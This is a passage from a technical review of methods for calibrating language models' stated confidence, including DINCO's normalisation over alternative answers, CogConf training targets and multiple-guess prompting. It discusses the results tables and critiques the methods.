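The paper's example is a model that has no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. It may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. If these were the only possible years, the total would be 120%, and dividing by it would give each year 50%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that the original figures may not be strictly irrational, because each query contains different information, namely that someone has suggested that particular year.

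The conference slides by Wang and Stengel-Eskin use 90% for each year, which gives a total of 1.8 and again 50% each. When the total is above 1, only the ratios between the confidences matter. The result also depends on how many candidates are listed, since three years at 60% each would come down to 33% each. If the two years had received 40% each, the total would be 0.8. Plain division would then raise both to 50%, although the low total more likely means that the list lacks the answer the model is most confident in. Keeping the denominator at 1 or above prevents this and leaves both at 40%.

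### Totals above 100%

In the June 2026 tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the totals for four-option MMLU questions averaged roughly 198% to 315% when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and a lower 135% to 243% when the options appeared in the user's message. Exactly one option in four is right, so a calibrated model would average 25% per option. A total of 315% means an average of 79%, or 54 points too high. When the options cover every possibility, the total therefore measures average overconfidence without an answer key.

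The difference between the two framings shows that part of the inflation comes from the model treating the answer as its own. This is the opposite of sycophancy, which would raise confidence in answers from the user. The effect is smaller for DINCO because its prompt presents every candidate as part of the user's message. Totals also exceeded 100% in that framing, so something else must contribute.

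Wang and Stengel-Eskin's explanation is suggestibility, which they expect to be strongest where the model knows little. To test it, they compared totals on questions that a model answered correctly with totals on questions that it got wrong. They considered three possible results:

- If the model recognised its own ignorance, totals would be near 1 when it was right and near 0 when it was wrong.
- If it firmly believed its wrong answers, the totals would be similar in both groups.
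- If it was suggestible, the totals would be higher when it was wrong.

For Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten candidates per question, the mean and median totals were higher when the model was wrong. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, meaning the model rejected every candidate, and many right answers had totals above 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the latter to educated guesses, which can be correct even when the model is uncertain. GPT-4.1 showed the same trend on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be difficult for frontier models.

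A uniform tendency to answer "yes" would not explain this result. It would raise the totals equally on right and wrong answers, so dividing by them would not help tell the two apart. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that putting a question in yes/no form significantly changes models' answers in English, German and Polish.

### Is the bias the same for every rival?

The derivation assumes that the same factor multiplies the confidence in every rival, which high totals alone do not establish. An earlier paper, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), implies a different correction. It uses a theory of human judgement in which a person combines a few mental samples with a prior expectation. Under this theory, the average reported probability equals the underlying belief multiplied by a factor below one, plus a constant.

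Suppose a model's reported confidence is 0.8 times its belief plus 0.1, and its belief is 80% for one answer and 5% for each of four others. The reported confidence is then 74% for the first answer and 14% for each of the others, a total of 1.30. Dividing by this total gives the first answer 57%, well below the 80% belief. Each extra alternative with a belief of 0% would add another 0.1 to the total. If the bias is an added constant, division therefore penalises a well-founded answer too heavily, and the excess grows with the number of alternatives.

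Zhu and Griffiths supported their account with sums of probabilities that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. The sums deviated further from zero when they had more added than subtracted terms, as expected if each judgement includes a constant. These models are old, and the larger ones deviated less.

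*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) provides a closer test. The study used 160 items, each with a text and three labels of which exactly one applies. It asked models about each label separately, and also asked them which of the three applies, a question for which the probabilities must add up to 1. One of the models, Jev, is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its separate probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. If all three were too high by the same factor, dividing them by their total should have reproduced the probabilities from the choice question. Instead, the division slightly increased the average gap per label between the two sets of probabilities, from 0.091 to 0.096.

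For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, division reduced the gap from 0.131 to 0.085, leaving most of the difference. That model's separate answers had summed to only 0.71 when Li and colleagues read them from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but the implied total was about 1.03 when the model wrote its probabilities as numbers. The bias therefore depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. DINCO never divides by less than 1, so it would leave a total of 0.71 uncorrected. The choice question is an imperfect standard because its probabilities may also be biased, but a shared factor clearly does not explain all of the inconsistency.

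Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples also include a case where the bias is far from equal. Qwen3-8B gave a confidence of 0.07 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin "played Chandni in the film Chandni Chowk to China", but 1.00 to the same sentence with stray asterisks in it.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the division whose result doesn't change when the same constant is added to every confidence. It replaces each confidence r(a) with exp(r(a)/τ), where τ is a setting chosen for each model, and then divides by the total. For Llama 3.2-3B on 2,000 questions, this reduced ECE from 0.161 to 0.065. However, the exponential compresses the scale. With four alternatives and the τ of 0.7 chosen for this model, the published formula cannot give more than 0.51, even when the model gives 1 to the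 main answer and 0 to the rest. This compression alone lowers ECE if a model is right about half the time.

Newer models do not always give inflated totals. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Potash put evidence in the prompt, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump, and asked for the probability of each possible cause in a separate query. The probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Because the prompt supplied the evidence, this does not test what the models do when they lack knowledge, which is when suggestibility should appear.

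The same models were less consistent in a harder test. Potash compared the probability a model gave directly for an event with the probability implied by its answers about the possible causes. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). But among the models with enough large gaps to judge, neither probability was reliably more accurate. Over all cases, the implied probability was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time. Inconsistency is therefore a useful sign of error, but removing it does not guarantee a more accurate probability.

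Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also found substantial inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns. They measured it by the profit that someone betting against the model's probabilities could guarantee. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this inconsistency tenfold, which fits the idea that mere context moves a model's confidence.

### Confidence at the top of the scale

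Even a perfect estimate of average overconfidence would not help much if a model states the same confidence for nearly every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68, and most of that separation came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling.

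Cacioli notes that later rescaling cannot restore an order that was missing from the model's stated confidences. Division can separate tied answers because it also uses the model's confidence in the alternatives. Suppose two answers both have a stated confidence of 100%, but the confidences of their alternatives add up to 0.2 for one and 3.0 for the other. Dividing each answer's confidence by the total, including its own, gives 83% and 25%. The tie remains only if the alternatives are saturated in the same way on both questions.

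Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured the effect as the share of answer pairs with different confidences. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this share was 67% for stated confidence, 73% for self-consistency, 83% for self-consistency with 100 samples, and 99.8% for DINCO.

Another way to break ties takes less computation. It averages the percentages a model could have written, weighted by the probabilities of their digits. If the model writes "95" but was almost as likely to write "85", the average is below 95. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 distinct percentages on each of four datasets, and that averaging raised this to at least 630 distinct values. The method needs no alternative answers, but the additional values are useful only if they rank right answers above wrong ones.

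### Results on short questions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the methods on about 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Each method that draws several answers was allowed ten, which DINCO splits into five alternatives and five samples. "Divided" means the divided confidence alone, and "averaged" means the full method. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

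| Model and questions | Stated | Text probability | Self-consistency | Divided | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.104 / 0.774 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.243 / 0.764 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.252 / 0.790 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
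| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.113 / 0.792 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioASQ | 0.255 / 0.801 | 0.215 / 0.743 | 0.120 / 0.727 | 0.107 / 0.828 | 0.071 / 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
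| Gemini-2.5-Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.098 / 0.773 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Division raised AUROC over stated confidence in every row, so on the same question, the total given to alternatives tends to be higher when the main answer is wrong. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.853 with division and 0.879 with averaging. ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.171 with division and 0.097 with averaging, and the Brier score fell from 0.242 to 0.190 and 0.155, respectively.

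In the calibration curves for Qwen3-8B, most answers fall in the highest confidence bins before the correction, and the points lie well below the diagonal because accuracy is much lower than confidence. With DINCO, the answers spread over the scale and the points lie closer to the diagonal. The stated confidence also gave users no good cut-off. Any threshold low enough to accept a useful share of right answers also accepted 24% of the wrong ones, because so many answers shared the top value. DINCO ranks right answers above wrong ones even among those with the top value.

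Division alone did not always improve calibration. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, it raised ECE from 0.153 to 0.194 and the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.169, although AUROC improved. This is probably because the penalty was too heavy for a model that answers many of these questions correctly.

This seems to happen often, judging by the averaged scores. If self-consistency and the divided confidence were both too high across the whole scale, the ECE of their average could not be lower than the midpoint of their two ECEs. It is lower in every row except Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-8B, the midpoint is about 0.20 and the averaged score's ECE is 0.097. So the two scores must err in opposite directions over at least part of the scale. Chat models' self-consistency is usually too high, so the divided confidence is probably the one that is too low. For example, if accuracy is 60% and the two scores are 80%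 and 40%, their average is exactly right. Part of DINCO's good calibration seems to come from this kind of cancellation, which the derivation does not guarantee.

With Qwen3-1.7B, division alone gave an ECE of 0.084, close to the best result for any model, but averaging it with self-consistency raised the ECE to 0.177. Self-consistency had an ECE of 0.233 and pulled the average back towards overconfidence. AUROC still improved, from 0.806 to 0.835, because the samples added information about which answers were right. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.164 to 0.179, so the loss in calibration outweighed the gain in discrimination.

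On SimpleQA, the probability of the answer's text had the highest AUROC for both models. With GPT-4.1, its AUROC was 0.800 against DINCO's 0.786, a difference that was not statistically significant. Text probability's ECE was 0.263, almost three times DINCO's 0.089. Someone deciding which of GPT-4.1's answers to check first could therefore use text probability and skip the alternatives, but DINCO is much better for estimating the chance that an answer is right.

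Division was weakest at discriminating right answers from wrong ones on these harder questions. Its AUROC was 0.729 for GPT-4.1 and 0.662 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both lower than plain self-consistency. Averaging closed this gap, so much of DINCO's discrimination on SimpleQA comes from the samples.

### The weights for duplicates and contradictions

The NLI weights are essential to the division. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed them for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of the divided confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358 and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778. Both figures are worse than the uncorrected stated confidence's ECE of 0.240 and AUROC of 0.817. The full method's ECE rose less, from 0.097 to 0.130, because half of its score comes from self-consistency.

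Without the weights, an answer's confidence falls when the alternatives include rewordings of it. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a right answer and 0.9 to each of two rewordings. The unweighted total is 2.7, so the confidence drops to 0.33 although neither rewording contradicts the answer. Beam search often returns such near-copies because it looks for probable text. In the Koechlin biography, one alternative differed from the main claim only in spelling the film's title "Chandani" instead of "Chandni". The model gave it a confidence of 0.81, and the contradiction weight reduced its contribution to zero.

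The choice of NLI model matters much less. Across four small models, DINCO's ECE for Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.088 and 0.108.

### Without access to probabilities

For services that return only text, Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model list candidate answers in a single reply and then state a percentage for each one in a separate query. In the mufti example, the total was 9.56, which reduced the confidence in "two years" from 100% to 10%.

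| SimpleQA, text output only | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, divided | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4.1, averaged | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, self-consistency | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.748 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, divided | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.595 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, averaged | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |

The averaged score is better calibrated than self-consistency for both models, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 these effects cancel out, leaving the Brier score practically the same, so a user without access to probabilities would gain little from using the alternatives with that model.

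Written percentages do not always limit the gains this much. On TriviaQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin kept beam search and replaced only the yes/no probability with a written percentage. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.232 with division and 0.117 with averaging, while its AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.870 with division and 0.857 with averaging. The weak results on SimpleQA may come from its difficulty or from the listed candidates, since the two experiments differ in both.

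### Longer texts

For biographies, Wang and Stengel-Eskin split each text into single claims and penalise the model's confidence in each claim separately. For each claim, the model uses beam search to write several plausible but false statements of the same kind. Self-consistency here measures how strongly other sampled biographies support the claim. The test used biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Each cell again gives ECE, then AUROC.

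| Model | Stated | Self-consistency | Divided | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.191 / 0.681 | 0.076 / 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.527 / 0.683 | 0.197 / 0.787 | 0.123 / 0.726 | 0.172 / 0.793 |

Both models' stated confidence in their claims was far too high, and division removed more than half of the calibration error. The average had roughly the same AUROC as self-consistency, so the alternatives improved calibration without making it much easier to find the false claims in a biography. For Gemma-3-4B, averaging raised ECE from 0.123 to 0.172. Averaging had also raised ECE for Qwen3-1.7B on trivia, but this time the Brier score improved, from 0.230 to 0.210.

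The average confidence over a whole biography also became a better guide to the biography's accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between this average and the share of true claims was −0.08 for stated confidence, 0.63 for self-consistency and 0.72 for DINCO. A reader could use this average to choose which biographies to check, even where the scores for individual claims are unreliable.

### Cost

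When both methods used ten answers per question, DINCO needed 32% more computation than self-consistency for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. The extra computation comes from judging each alternative, while the NLI model accounts for less than 1% of the total. Self-consistency with 100 samples used 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and was still worse calibrated.

The budget does not need to be split evenly between alternatives and samples. Results were similar when alternatives received anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of it, but clearly worse when all of it went to one or the other.

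The number of separate requests matters more on a commercial service. DINCO takes about 17 per question: one for the main answer, five to complete the alternatives, six to judge the candidates and five for the samples. Self-consistency with ten samples takes 11. Most of the extra replies are a single word.

One variant reduces the extra computation from 32% to 10% by asking the model whether an alternative is correct immediately after the model writes it, in the same conversation. ECE changed little, rising from 0.097 to 0.109 for Qwen3-8B and falling from 0.121 to 0.089 for Gemma-3-4B. AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.045 across the four models tested. Part of this drop may be because the variant presents every alternative as the model's own answer, the framing in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found confidence to be most inflated.

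## Whether wrong answers are concentrated or scattered

Suppose six of ten sampled responses give the main answer. The other four may all give the same alternative, or each may give a different one. Self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases, but the gap measure gives lower confidence when the four are the same, while the entropy measure gives lower confidence when they all differ.

### One strong rival

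The argument for a heavier penalty on a single rival comes from the theory of voting. Suppose that independent voters choose between two options and each is right with probability p. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right, once the votes are known, as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

where d is the majority's lead. With p = 0.7, a split of eight to six gives 0.845. A split of six to four gives the same result, because only the lead matters.

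An invented example extends this to a question with seven possible answers, all equally likely to be right at the outset. A model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If six of ten samples give one answer and the other four all give another, the first answer has a 94% probability of being right. If the other four all differ from each other, the probability is 99.6%.

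*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves a related result for a fixed chance of a right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples. If every wrong sample gives the same alternative, the most common answer among three samples is right 35% of the time. If the wrong samples split evenly between two alternatives, it is right 42% of the time. As the number of samples grows, accuracy falls towards zero in the first case and rises towards 100% in the second.

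These calculations are of little use when a model has learned a false answer and gives it more probability than the correct one. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how much agreement would rule this out. If the most likely wrong answer never takes more than 1/L of the probability that goes to wrong answers, then any answer with a share above 1/L must be right. The paper estimates L for three vision-language models that read the same data from differently drawn charts. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the required share at 67% to 75%, so six matching samples out of ten would not be enough.

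Models seem more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when they reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. This index is 1 for four identical errors, 0.5 for a split of three to one and 0 for four different errors. Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning on five sets of maths, science and general questions, and the index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on four-option science questions.

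Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two settings produced errors on different questions. The pattern remained when Althoubi kept only questions with at least two wrong samples in each setting, although many of the individual differences were within statistical noise.

### Scatter as a sign of guessing

The opposite view is that scattered answers show a model has no real knowledge of the subject. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model is guessing like this, six matching samples may only show which guess it makes most often.

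Scatter among a model's sampled answers is a good warning sign of errors that vary between samples, but not of errors the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well entropy over the samples detects Llama 3.1 8B's errors on science questions. AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all the samples repeated the same error.

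When answers scatter widely, the main answer usually has a small share of the samples, so self-consistency is already low. Most of this evidence therefore leaves open whether scatter helps predict if the main answer is right once that share is fixed at six in ten. In that case, the voting argument favours a heavier penalty when the remaining answers all agree on one rival, provided that the model has no systematic preference for a wrong answer. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the gap between the top two answers' shares, which penalises a single rival more than scattered ones, beat plain agreement for only some models.

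### How CogConf scores a question

Li and colleagues combine the two views in CogConf (short for "cognitive confidence"), which they presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. CogConf is a training target for the confidence a model states, and calculating it requires an answer key.

The method draws ten answers per question and sorts them into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions such as "I don't know". It then groups the incorrect answers by meaning and calculates the entropy H of the groups, which is zero when all the errors are the same. Let s be the share of samples that are correct, a the share that abstain and N the number of samples. The target is

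- λ(1 − a)(1 − H / log N) if no sample is correct
- s + λ(1 − s) · H / log N if at least one sample is correct

In the second case, H includes the abstentions as one more group of errors. The coefficient λ is 0.25. With λ = 0, the target is s, which Li and colleagues call sampling accuracy.

| Ten samples | Sampling accuracy | CogConf |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 4 identical errors | 0.60 | 0.60 |
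| 6 correct, 3 identical errors and 1 other | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 6 correct, 4 different errors | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 6 correct, 4 abstentions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 correct, 9 identical errors | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 correct, 9 different errors | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 10 identical errors | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 identical errors, 5 abstentions | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 different errors | 0 | 0 |

Scattered errors raise the target when the model is sometimes right, because no single alternative competes strongly with the right answer. If the model is never right, the target is higher when it keeps giving the same wrong answer, because Li and colleagues take repetition as a sign that the model firmly believes that answer.

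The target jumps at the boundary between the two cases. Replacing one of ten identical errors with a right answer lowers the target from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the model has become more accurate. If the ten errors are all different, the same change raises the target from 0 to 0.31.

Li and colleagues also found that CogConf was better than sampling accuracy at predicting whether the model's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.881 against 0.850 for Llama-3-8B, and 0.856 against 0.839 for Mistral-7B. The gain probably comes from questions with some correct samples. When no sample is correct, the final answer is almost always wrong too, so scoring some of those questions higher cannot improve the ranking. This supports the heavier penalty on a single rival. The model's judgement of its own answer scored 0.650 and 0.562, but comparing CogConf with measures that need no answer key is less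 fair, because CogConf uses the key to identify the correct samples.

### Confidence in questions the model always gets wrong

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) defines calibration in the strict sense as confidence matching accuracy, and by that definition a target of 0.25 for ten identical errors is strange. If a model repeats the same error on each of 100 questions and states 25% confidence each time, its ECE on those questions is 0.25. Using the share of sampled answers that are correct as the target would give the right value, zero.

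Ten wrong samples cannot prove that a model will never answer correctly. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a 35% chance of getting all ten wrong, so a small positive target could be reasonable. But this does not explain why the target should be 0.25 when the errors are identical and 0 when they differ.

This is because Li and colleagues want the confidence to reflect the model's belief. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) takes that aim further. It defines a model's intrinsic confidence by how rarely its samples contradict the answer, whether or not the answer is true. By that definition, an error repeated ten times should get a confidence close to 1, and CogConf would give the same result with λ = 1. The value of 0.25 is a compromise that matches neither the model's belief nor its accuracy.

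CogConf is also never lower than sampling accuracy. If a model gives one random sample as its answer, sampling accuracy is its chance of being right, so any addition makes the target too high. The addition for scattered errors makes more sense if the model gives its most common answer, which is more likely to be right when the errors are scattered. The addition for repeated errors makes calibration worse whichever way the model chooses its answer.

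How much this matters depends on how often none of a model's sampled answers is correct. For Gemma 3 4B, this happened on 36% of questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models and found no correct answer in about 12% of cases. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the responses 43% of the time.

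### Training a model towards the target

CogAlign is the training method that goes with CogConf. The model answers a question and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to

1 − 2 · |stated confidence / 10 − CogConf|

plus a bonus of 0.25 if the answer is correct. The target depends only on the question. If six of the ten earlier samples were correct and the other four repeated one error, the target is 0.60, and the model earns most by stating 6 whether its new answer is right or wrong.

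The absolute difference in this formula creates another problem for calibration, because it rewards stating the median target in a group rather than the average. Suppose a model always answers 80 questions correctly and always repeats one error on each of 20 others, but cannot tell the two groups apart. Its targets are 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, and its accuracy is 80%. Leaving out the bonus, it earns an average of 0.70 by stating 100% confidence on every question and 0.46 by stating 80%. Training towards sampling accuracy with the same formula has this problem too. A squared difference would favour the average target, which is 80% for sampling accuracy and 85% for CogConf.

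Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA and from CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives average results on test questions from both sets, and each cell lists ECE, AUROC and accuracy in that order. Rewarding Doubt is an existing method that scores confidence directly against correctness with a logarithmic rule.

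| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 / 0.594 / 69.8% | 0.273 / 0.610 / 69.6% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.098 / 0.621 / 68.8% | 0.153 / 0.627 / 69.1% |
| Towards sampling accuracy | 0.102 / 0.614 / 68.8% | 0.148 / 0.702 / 68.1% |
| Towards CogConf | 0.075 / 0.642 / 70.2% | 0.078 / 0.727 / 69.5% |

CogConf gave the best calibration and discrimination for both models. Most of the improvement in Llama's ECE came from training towards sampling accuracy, which lowered ECE from 0.265 to 0.102. CogConf lowered it by a further 0.027, perhaps partly because accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher with CogConf. If a model is overconfident across the whole scale, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.01 even when confidence stays the same.

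A second test compared questions the model always answered correctly with questions where it gave no correct answer and its wrong answers were widely scattered. Before training, its average stated confidence was 9.9 out of 10 on the first group and 9.3 on the second. These averages were 8.1 and 6.9 after training towards sampling accuracy, and 9.1 and 5.4 after training towards CogConf. The CogConf model separated the two groups much better, but its average confidence was still above 50% on questions it almost never got right.

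Li and colleagues attribute the wider separation to a clearer training signal, but the targets do not support this explanation. On the first group of questions, both targets are 1. On the second, sampling accuracy is 0 and CogConf is below 0.05, so the target difference between the groups is slightly smaller with CogConf. The improvement must come either indirectly, from training on other questions, or from chance variation between training runs. Li and colleagues report one result per setting, without error margins.

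A small change in the training procedure can evidently matter more than the choice between two similar targets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 4B to state what fraction of its ten sampled answers were correct, using supervised examples instead of rewards. In the planned experiment, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing a filter on the training questions then gave a strong positive result.

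### Transfer to other datasets and the choice of λ

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on four question sets that they had not used in training. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model and questions | No training | Towards sampling accuracy | Towards CogConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ScienceQA | 0.228 / 0.552 | 0.060 / 0.692 | 0.063 / 0.704 |
| Llama, SportQA | 0.407 / 0.549 | 0.213 / 0.670 | 0.140 / 0.672 |
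| Llama, StrategyQA | 0.254 / 0.582 | 0.054 / 0.620 | 0.033 / 0.641 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 0.211 / 0.553 | 0.029 / 0.584 | 0.026 / 0.599 |
| Mistral, ScienceQA | 0.193 / 0.596 | 0.063 / 0.680 | 0.062 / 0.734 |
| Mistral, SportQA | 0.312 / 0.576 | 0.184 / 0.748 | 0.049 / 0.734 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 0.225 / 0.550 | 0.112 / 0.593 | 0.070 / 0.638 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 0.206 / 0.560 | 0.063 / 0.646 | 0.062 / 0.662 |

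The improvements carried over to new subjects. Average ECE fell from 0.25 without training to 0.10 with sampling accuracy and 0.06 with CogConf. Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65 and 0.67, respectively. CogConf beat sampling accuracy in seven of the eight rows by each measure.

The sports questions account for much of CogConf's advantage in calibration. Without them, the average ECE is 0.064 for sampling accuracy and 0.053 for CogConf. For Llama, accuracy on those questions was much higher after training towards CogConf (59.3% against 51.1%), which could explain the whole difference in ECE. Rewarding Doubt had a lower ECE than CogConf for Llama on SportQA (0.075) and for Mistral on ARC-Challenge (0.032).

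The answer key is needed only during training, after which the model states its confidence in a single reply, with no extra samples. A user could not calculate CogConf for a new question without a key, because the formula depends on knowing which samples are right.

The comparison with sampling accuracy is also the only test of λ, since it effectively compares λ = 0 with λ = 0.25. Unlike an ordinary penalty strength, a larger λ raises the target. The results do not show whether 0.25 is the best value, or whether the bonus for repeated errors helps at all. Setting λ to zero only for questions with no correct sample would test that bonus separately.

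## Showing the model alternatives before it states its confidence

A researcher can also let the model adjust its own confidence instead of using a formula to subtract from it. The prompt shows the model some alternative answers, or asks it to list them, and the researcher expects it to state a lower confidence in its main answer.

The idea comes from psychology, where "considering the opposite" means thinking about how a judgement could be wrong before settling on it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applied it to chat models. The paper cites Lord, Lepper and Preston, who described it in 1985 as a way to correct social judgements, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, who used it in 2000 to counter anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it.

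### Listing several guesses

Tian and colleagues asked each model for one, two or four guesses in a single reply, with a probability for each. They treated the guess with the highest probability as the model's main answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives ECE with one guess, then with four. All five models are now several generations old.

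| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, every model was better calibrated with four guesses than with one. On TriviaQA, the models were already close to calibrated, and the changes were small, with improvements in some cases and declines in others.

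The extra guesses helped less with ranking answers by confidence. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the answers are when a user keeps only the most confident ones, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With four guesses instead of one, this measure rose in five of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. Listing guesses therefore seems mainly to lower confidence overall. Rescaling can also do this, but unlike listing, it needs labelled questions. After Tian and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's confidences on SciQ with a single fitted number, its Brier score was 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four.

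It is also unclear whether the models considered alternatives at all. The single-reply prompt has the model write its first guess and that guess's probability before it writes any alternative. The request for four guesses may be enough to make it reserve some probability for the others.

A two-step version avoids this problem by having the model write all its guesses first and give the probabilities in a second reply. With GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, ECE in this version fell from 0.340 with one guess to 0.130 with four. When the model instead reasoned step by step before giving a single guess, ECE was 0.323, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

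### When the right answer is among the options

Another way to present alternatives is to make the question multiple-choice. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, did this with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the recipient was Michio Sugeno. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as three other dates. Each model then answered every question twice, once without options and once with the right answer and the three wrong ones listed in random order.

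| Model | Accuracy, free → options | ECE, free → options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% → 44% | 0.810 → 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% → 46% | 0.799 → 0.367 |

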